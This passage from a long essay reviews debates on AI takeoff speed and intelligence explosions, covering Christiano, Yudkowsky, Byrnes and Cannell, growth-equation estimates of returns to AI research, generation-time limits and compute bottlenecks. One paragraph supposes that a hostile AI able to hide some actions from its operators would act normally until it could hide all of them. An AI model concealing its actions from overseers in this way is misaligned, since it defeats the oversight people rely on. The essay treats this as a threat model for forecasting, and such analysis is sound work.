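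Investors' incentives make this more than a truism. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much for an AI that would merely transform the economy. They would have made enormous profits for six months before the stronger system existed, so it is hard to see why everyone would have passed up the chance. Christiano therefore expects economic growth to pass through 30 percent a year on its way from 3 percent to 3,000 percent. This is why his test for a gradual takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

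Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse version will precede a powerful AI but denies that it has to matter much. Before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A nuclear reactor that can almost sustain a chain reaction produces almost no power. Similarly, an AI with nearly all the right parts might have little use outside the laboratory.

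In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy grows at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. He expects governments to keep even useful AI from showing up in the growth figures. An AI might design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it would take far longer. An AI might also drive perfectly years before it is legally allowed on the road. A hostile AI would have its own reason to wait. If it could hide most of its actions from its operators, but not all, it would do best to avoid anything suspicious until it could hide them all.

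Regulation is a good reason not to rely on economic output as a warning sign, but a weaker reason to expect no warning at all, since companies can use AI to write software or run their own research without asking permission. Christiano made the related point in Yudkowsky and Christiano that if a prototype able to end the world could come out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too, and they don't. Yudkowsky again pointed partly to bureaucracy, but he also expected the decisive system to be the first to reach "the real core of generality", an idea Christiano thought was "bonkers". They agree that ordinary technologies usually improve bit by bit, but disagree about whether general intelligence has a core that a system either has or lacks.

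In the conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky found few forecasts on which they differed, because Yudkowsky thought things might look normal until the end. They did differ about investment. Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research. He expected annual spending to reach something like trillions before AI transformed everything, with AI revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulators would block most of the profitable uses.

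Investment has since grown enormously. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt said this growth was evidence for gradual takeoff, but favored it by only about two to one. At that ratio, someone who had been 90 percent sure of a sudden takeoff would still be about 82 percent sure. The growth should change Byrnes's view even less, since nearly all the money went into language models and he expects the jump to come from something else.

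### Past inventions

Both sides appeal to history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a version of Christiano's test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution doesn't count as sudden by this standard. This supports Christiano only weakly, because estimates of the world economy in 4000 BC involve a lot of guesswork. World output also combines the effects of thousands of technologies, so any one of them could improve suddenly without a visible jump in the total.

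Some technologies, such as ships, computers and chess programs, have improved step by step, and others have improved suddenly. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's examples of sudden change include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the atomic bomb. The Wrights built earlier machines, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. His AI examples are AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected.

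Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in ability to how little anyone had spent on Go before. Individual programmers had written many of the earlier programs, so when a large laboratory took up the problem, it made several years' worth of progress at once. He predicts fewer such jumps in a field where many companies already spend as much as they can.

That explanation fits Go fairly well but doesn't cover the atomic bomb, which was a jump even though it came from one of the most expensive research projects in history. Nuclear chain reactions have a physical threshold, below which extra effort produces hardly any energy, and nobody knows whether general intelligence has one too. The explanation is also compatible with Byrnes's scenario, because if jumps happen where few people have invested, a small group working on brain-like learning is more likely to produce one than a company with a hundred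 billion dollars of chips. Byrnes himself says that people have already spent billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, but most of that money went to neuroscience, not to building AI.

Whether ability jumps also depends on the period you measure. Greenblatt looked at one training run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without human games. Between its 15th and 40th hours, it went from about the strength of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But computers took many years to pass through the human range at both chess and Go, counting from the first programs that could play at all. The 25 hours are the right comparison if researchers already have the finished algorithm and only have to run it, as in Byrnes's fastest case, while the longer history is a better guide if they are still improving the algorithm.

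Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an argument about GPT-3, the 2020 model whose range of abilities surprised many researchers. The model's score on a standard test of text prediction roughly continued an existing trend, but nobody could have told from the trend which abilities would appear at which score. Alexander also imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year. Going from an IQ of 5 to 15 earns it a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 lets it transform society. A smooth trend in a technical measure is therefore weak evidence that the effects will be smooth, unless someone knows how the measure relates to them.

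### Why nobody has found it yet

If a much better kind of AI were possible, a company would surely have found it already, given how much money is at stake. *Foom & Doom 1* partly agrees, since very profitable technologies rarely turn out to have been possible many years before anyone thought of them. Byrnes knows of a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are weak evidence that this could happen when companies are spending billions of dollars a year looking for it.

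Byrnes's other example, in 2025, was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He imagined a critic saying that someone would surely have solved it if companies had spent billions of dollars on it over the last decade. Byrnes answered that this was possible, but not necessarily true. He added that the proof didn't have to be complicated just because the problem was hard, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

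In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

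Byrnes's basic point still holds. Generations of mathematicians failed to solve the problem even though it was solvable, so a long search without success doesn't show that there is nothing to find.

The proof counts more clearly against Byrnes's comparison of language models to search engines and other research tools. Search engines had been around for decades without anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis. If AI can help with a problem that hard, it might also help find a new learning algorithm, and AI would then already be speeding up research when the new kind of AI arrived.

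But the proof doesn't show that a simple core of intelligence exists, or that AI could find one. Mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove, and a computer could check every line. Nobody can write down in advance what a better learning algorithm looks like, and the only way to test one may be to train a model with it and see what the model can do.

### How close brains are to the limit

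Jacob Cannell also thinks the brain is a general learning machine, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) argues that brains are already close to the best engineering can do. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, and Cannell replies that no practical machine gets near that minimum. By his estimate, the brain does about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts. A machine a million times as efficient would use about one electronvolt per operation, which Cannell considers too little for a conventional chip to work reliably. More exotic machines might manage it, but they would probably have to be much larger or slower.

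Cannell makes a similar case about software. Evolution tried out brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distantly related animals. AI researchers later settled on much the same solution, large neural networks. Cannell concludes that a design many times better is unlikely to remain undiscovered. He compares this with video games. Programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new console, and no programmer, however clever, will get a modern game engine to run on a 1970s Atari.

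If Cannell is right, it is hard to get far beyond the brain's efficiency, but Byrnes's argument only requires an AI roughly as efficient as a brain, which people could then make larger and faster and copy many times. If existing AI is much less efficient than the brain, catching up would itself be a big jump. So the important question is how much computing a brain does, and estimates differ enormously. The table shows how long ten data-centre chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take to do as much computing as each estimate requires.

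| Estimate | Operations | Time on ten chips |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for training a human-level AI | 2×10²² | 23 days |
| A human lifetime, according to a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* | 3×10²³ | About a year |
| Cannell's low estimate for training a human-level AI | 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| Cannell's high estimate | 10²⁶ | 317 years |

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* gets its range by multiplying the brain's operations per second by about 32 years of learning and converting the result to what a graphics chip would need. GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ operations fall inside that range, which would mean AI companies were already using about as much computing as a brain does, leaving no large gap for a new algorithm to close. Byrnes's numbers imply that they were using a thousand times more than necessary.Aside from these estimates, settling the question requires knowing what the brain computes.

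At Cannell's low estimate, about 400 such chips could finish the work in a month, so even that much computation wouldn't be limited to a few giant companies. Finishing in a month at his high estimate would take nearly 40,000 chips.

### What would slow it down

A gradualist can accept most of Byrnes's list of easy improvements and still say that people would use them early. If extra speed and extra copies make an AI much better, developers will add both before it reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still lacks. By then the easy improvements would already be in use, so they could not cause a jump afterwards.

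*Foom & Doom 1* answers that this can't be true of every ingredient, because something has to be slow for the takeoff to last years. That ingredient must let the new AI do impressive things that are clearly steps toward AGI, yet keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 papers about how the brain works, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the main idea.

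The discussion below the post produced two candidates. Greenblatt's is efficiency. He argues that the first version of a new algorithm is usually poor, and might need a thousand times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Making it as efficient as a brain would take time, and the supply of chips would limit it until then. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a huge cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. A thousand times Byrnes's own figure is 2×10²⁵ operations, the same as GPT-4, so several companies could afford this version. But the argument depends on there being an inefficient version, because nobody will need the cluster if the algorithm works well as soon as it works at all.

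The other candidate is a list of separate discoveries. One commenter supposed that the brain depends on about 20 innovations, each hard to find. Researchers who had found only some of them might build an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a system with parts missing wouldn't do anything that language models can't already do, so nobody would count it as progress towards AGI. This is hard to believe about a system as capable as an unskilled worker. A machine that could learn any simple job by watching someone for an afternoon would be very valuable, and language models can't do that.

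Greenblatt also argued that developers would combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text. Imitation easily gets a system a good part of the way to human ability, even if its own way of learning is still weak. An early version would then be useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, leaving more time between useful and superhuman systems.

Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. Byrnes argues that a device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would make it harder for her to learn. He agrees that learning to predict what Bob would say helps, but that is different from imitating him. Greenblatt replied that the label doesn't matter. He argued that people learn a great deal from other people, that language models get better at many tasks by training on other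 people's code, and that developers would find some way to use the same data because it would be worthwhile.

Go offers a little evidence. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and Greenblatt guesses that it moved through the human range considerably more slowly than AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. Byrnes himself compares language models to the older Go programs and the next kind of AI to AlphaGo. As Greenblatt pointed out, this comparison implies that language models will do a substantial share of human work before the new AI overtakes them, and that overtaking them will take a year or two and vast amounts of computing. That would still be a fast takeoff, but it would require far more resources than a few people with a graphics card have.

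In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* about the many small improvements that have made language models cheaper to train over the years. Gradualists expect a new kind of AI to need a similar series of improvements. Byrnes thinks people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real ones came about because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing, which a brain-like AGI wouldn't. This fits his other views, but it again relies on the guess that such an AGI would need very little of either.

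In 2025, Greenblatt estimated about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips would go from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. Byrnes's scenario is broader, allowing up to two years. Greenblatt thought a more modest jump was more likely, with about a 10 percent chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a sudden advance would equal at least two years of ordinary AI progress. He thought people working on AI safety tended to underrate this possibility.

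## How self-improvement could speed itself up

If AI reaches the level of a human AI researcher without a sudden jump, a hard takeoff has to come from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, faster, and that research produces better AI. Sceptics accept that this loop exists, since AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, but they doubt that it is strong enough to keep accelerating.

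### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce the problem. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Such a reaction grows if the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until the factor reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

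An AI that works on improving AI can use its gains to make the next improvement. In what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", the gains are too small to keep the process going. Suppose gains rise only with the base-2 logarithm of the hours worked. An AI that spends a million hours improving itself gains about 20 units of ability, because 2 to the 20th power is about a million. If those 20 units are worth 20 extra hours of work, the AI can spend 1,000,020 hours on its next attempt, but it again gains about 20 units, so reinvesting has achieved practically nothing.

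If the factor is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows like this, and AI would speed it up over years as it took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. A factor far above 1 gives the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rewrites its own software or gets more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The main argument for it was that people invented farming, science and computers but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so its growth should be much faster than ours has been.

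The speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between generations as well as the multiplication factor. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had produced a factor of 1.0006 alone, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

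Yudkowsky left open how large the returns would be for AI. Most recent work on this question uses an equation from economics.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how technology grows when ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

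For AI, $A$ is usually the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work of a given quality it gets out of a chip. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how well research divides among them. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 1$, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that a fixed research staff can achieve.

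With a fixed staff and any $\beta$ above zero, growth slows down. In Jones's model, the economy escapes this because the population grows and supplies more researchers. AI can supply its own. If AI does all the research, a company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers is then the amount of computing, $C$, times the efficiency, so $L = CA$. Putting this into the equation gives:

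$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Here $k$ is $\delta C^{\lambda}$, which stays constant as long as the company buys no more chips. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the speed of research by $2^{\lambda}$. It also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the speed by $2^{\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, $p$ is above 1 and percentage growth keeps rising. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if $\beta$ is larger, percentage growth falls.

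The literature often puts this as a ratio, the *returns to research effort*, $r = \lambda/\beta$. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Since $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$ exactly when $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, $r$ and $p$ cross 1 together. They are otherwise different numbers. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $p$ is 1.5 and $r$ is 2, while $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give the same $p$ and an $r$ of 6. (Confusingly, Ord uses the letter $r$ for the exponent $p$.)

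As an illustration, suppose efficiency starts out tripling every year. That is a growth rate $g_0$ of about 1.1 a year, counted continuously, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. Solving the equation gives the growth rate after $t$ years:

$$g(t) = \frac{g_0}{1 - (p-1)\,g_0\,t}$$

With $p = 1.5$, the denominator falls to 0.1 after about 1.6 years, and progress is ten times as fast as at the start. With $p = 0.9$, the denominator rises to 2 after about nine years, and progress is half as fast as at the start. The table shows how efficient the software would be, as a multiple of its starting efficiency.

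| Time since the start | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 18 months | 4.6 | 5.2 | 32 |
| 20 months | 5.4 | 6.2 | 140 |

These futures would be hard to tell apart by measuring efficiency in the first six months. Software can also improve a lot even as its progress slows. With $p = 0.9$, it is about 1,000 times as efficient by the time the pace has halved.

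With $p = 1.5$, the equation gives infinite efficiency after 1.8 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run out of food, and the equation could likewise fit a large part of an intelligence explosion before something stopped it.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In one version of the calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used growth rates of 1.1 a year for efficiency and 0.85 a year for the number of researchers, based on OpenAI's staff, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year. That makes $r$ about 1.3.

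They also estimated $r$ from the history of three subfields of AI, and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its case on these figures. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

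Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, allowing for an error of ten times in either direction. With the chips it has for running models, OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to a day. The estimate is the first number divided by the second, and it assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's models.

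To estimate the speed of the loop, they average the three subfields and get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $p$ is 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings have, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so what would take a year at today's rate takes about five weeks.

Those 17 months would bring as much progress as a little over three years at today's pace, so most of any explosion would come later. But the calculation starts at today's pace, which assumes that adding 20 million AI researchers would not immediately speed up progress.

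The value of $\lambda$, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles their progress, but $\lambda$ is supposed to represent wasted effort, and economists normally keep it at or below 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. So we can tell from $r$ whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly.

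The uncertainty about $r$ itself is more serious. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. Part of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of counting researchers. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields and captures little of the work inside companies.

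Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value of $r$ could be lower or higher than estimated. Companies were rapidly adding chips during the period that the estimates cover, and some improvements attributed to software may have worked only because of the extra chips. An explosion driven by software alone couldn't rely on added chips. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, allowing for the role of computing power cuts $r$ to about a third, which puts it below 1. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise $r$.

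Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, took a position between the sceptics and those who expect extreme acceleration. They expected a significant extra speed-up around the time AI overtakes the best people in broad areas of science and engineering, but said their results relied heavily on guesswork. Their central estimate of $r$ was 1.2, with a range from 0.4, at which the loop dies away quickly, to 3.6, at which it speeds up dramatically.

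Based on these estimates, Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion is possible, that AI hasn't yet improved research productivity enough to start one, and that the newest systems are probably getting close. They want governments to make companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since better estimates of $r$ depend on this information. Even then, historical data may not settle the matter, because economists have tested this equation on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

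### The case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who made early and accurate predictions about solar power, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. In terms of Fermi's pile, that is a multiplication factor of about 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a month's worth of progress leads to another 0.2 months' worth, then 0.04, and so on. The total is 1.25 months, so feedback adds a quarter to the original improvement.

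Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists the main arguments against one. According to OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Returns also diminish, so each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money. Naam also sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas share his doubts about an explosion, and they too conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Unlike Naam, they find that progress has accelerated, although each unit of it has cost more.

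Diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration, because the growth equation already includes them. Ideas get harder to find whenever $\beta$ is above zero, but the loop still accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger. Sceptics need to show that ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. The LessWrong post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that the effort needed for the next improvement may rise along with the AI's ability to supply it. That is possible, but most of the central estimates of $r$ suggest that the loop would accelerate.

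Naam's figure is hard to reconcile with those estimates. He concludes from current data that even fully autonomous self-improvement would be 5 to 10 times too weak to run away. The estimates of $r$ also assume that AI does all the research, yet most of their central values are above 1. Computing may explain part of the gap, since Ho and Whitfill's $r$ falls below 1 once they account for it. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026) argues that even full automation wouldn't make diminishing returns disappear. This is true, but they might not be strong enough to stop the loop.

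That post makes a better objection to the idea of 20 million AI researchers. Its evidence is that adding more agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) speeds up work on many problems but helps much less with hard ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. In the growth equation, this would mean a very small $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 0.2 for copies of the same model, the loop would accelerate only if ideas got harder to find very slowly. Estimates based on a few thousand human researchers, who all think differently, can't rule out a value that low.

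A company could get around some of the problem by making its AI researchers faster, because one researcher who works ten times as fast doesn't repeat the work of nine others. How far the models improve also matters, and Naam's evidence is about copies of today's models. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

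In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that models will become central to AI development, but that using more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste. He cites a "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that further progress would become harder as science understood intelligence better. Yudkowsky answered arguments of this kind by saying that uranium doesn't try to push the control rod back out. An intelligent agent looks for ways round obstacles, and a company full of AI researchers could study the waste and try to reduce it. This is a good reason not to treat today's obstacles as permanent, though human organisations also study their own waste and still have a lot of it.

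The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the opposite forecast. As Smith reports, Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. In both fields, a model can try many ideas, check the results and learn from thousands of rounds of practice. Patel also says that models already work at about ten times human speed. The comparison with mathematics fits small experiments better than changes whose benefits appear only in a very large model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with critics that models are less productive because they lack some basic learning abilities.

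### Improvement in rounds

AI progress comes in steps, although the growth equation treats it as continuous. A company trains a model, the model helps with research, and the results go into the next model. Ord calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*. He compares the process to a microphone near its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short for most people to notice, but an AI company's steps can last months.

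The growth equation predicts that progress goes to infinity in a finite time for any $p$ above 1, but this may not happen if the AI improves in steps. Suppose each round takes six months and squares the AI's ability, so that a score of 2 becomes 4, then 16, then 256. After three years the score is about 18 billion billion. That is much faster than exponential growth, but the score is still finite, as it would be after any finite number of such rounds.

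Self-improvement could reach infinity in a finite time only by going through infinitely many rounds, so the rounds would have to get shorter. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AIs running on them do all the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

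Ord turned this into a theorem. Let $T_n$ be the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ability goes to infinity in a finite time if and only if:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \ \text{is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Self-improvement can produce infinite ability in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite, however much each round adds. If they take a year, then a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months, and ability becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit.

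In practice, rounds of self-improvement can't become arbitrarily short. A model can rewrite the program that feeds it tasks in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades.

Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46.5 months, and each one after that takes a month. Growth is then exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year. So a minimum generation time prevents infinite growth in a finite time but doesn't necessarily make progress slow. As Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

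The theorem is a stronger objection to very short takeoffs. If each round of self-improvement takes three months, about as long as some of the largest training runs, a six-month takeoff has room for only two rounds, which would have to take the system all the way from AGI to superintelligence. A takeoff of a few days would need rounds lasting hours, or one round that produced nearly all the improvement.

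Ord's own outline of an explosion begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth speeds up as AI takes over and the rounds of improvement get shorter, then settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter. It slows as ability approaches some limit. While the rounds are getting shorter, growth is faster than exponential but stays finite. The growth equation can't produce this pattern, because any $p$ above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, and a $p$ of 1 or less gives exponential or slower growth. When rounds have a minimum length, finite growth that is faster than exponential becomes the normal case.

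This makes an explosion hard to recognise from early measurements. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, someone using the growth equation might conclude that it was heading for infinity, but that pattern could also continue indefinitely without reaching it. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would show whether the rounds were getting shorter and how much further they could shrink.

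### Efficiency and intelligence

In most of these calculations, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software. Doubling it lets a company run twice as many AI researchers but doesn't make them smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. Chan and colleagues account for smarter AI by assuming that gains in ability raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

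Intelligence is hard to put into an equation partly because nobody has agreed on a scale for it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that intelligence is growing "exponentially" may depend on the scale as much as on the machine. Ord shows that whether intelligence grows without limit depends less on the scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

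*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes another drawback of treating intelligence as a quantity of labour. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks per chip. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, which isn't how most people use the words.

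An intelligence explosion needs quick improvement in both AI's capability (the range of tasks it can do) and its efficiency (how much work it can do with the same chips). Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and every task is indispensable. However efficient the AI becomes, human researchers still have to do the remaining 10 percent, and even if they all concentrate on it, research can go at most ten times as fast as before. If capability improves without efficiency, AI can do more kinds of task, but a company has to spread the same chips over all of them and has no more AI labour than before.

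Tadepalli first compares the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff at the leading companies, about 2.4-fold. The resulting $r$ is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. After he removes the part of this growth that came from extra computing, the return on capability is 3.45, well above the required 1.

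The estimate for capability depends on METR's 96 tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research. METR chose tasks that it could time and score, and research that is hard to score may also be harder to automate. The estimate's interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so capability could still be the obstacle.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that growth differ about tenfold, so measuring it better would help more than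 measuring anything else in his model.

Even unlimited efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord thinks performance could level off on other tasks. An AI might then write and test any amount of code with very little computing power, yet be no better than a person at judging which business to start.

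## Limits from compute, data, hard tasks and training time

In the growth equation, AI research depends only on researchers and ideas. A company with 20 million AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, data to train on, people for any work the AI can't do, and months for each large training run. A shortage of any of these could slow or stop the feedback loop, even with $r$ above 1.

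### Chips for experiments

To find out whether an idea improves a model, researchers usually have to train one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments. If a million researchers were added but the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have less computing for experiments.

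How much this matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. A good researcher drops bad ideas before testing them, learns more from each test and stops a failing run early. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 1 or more, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips without limit. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits the speed of progress, however many researchers there are. At σ = 0, more researchers are useless without more chips, and vice versa.

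The usual formula appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group that Davidson later joined:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is computing power and $L$ is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight on computing power, $\alpha$, is assumed to be a half. When $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as research labour grows, so $Y$ cannot rise above $\alpha^{1/\rho}$ if computing power stays at today's level. The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be if only research labour grew.

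| σ | 1,000 times the researchers | 1,000,000 times the researchers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

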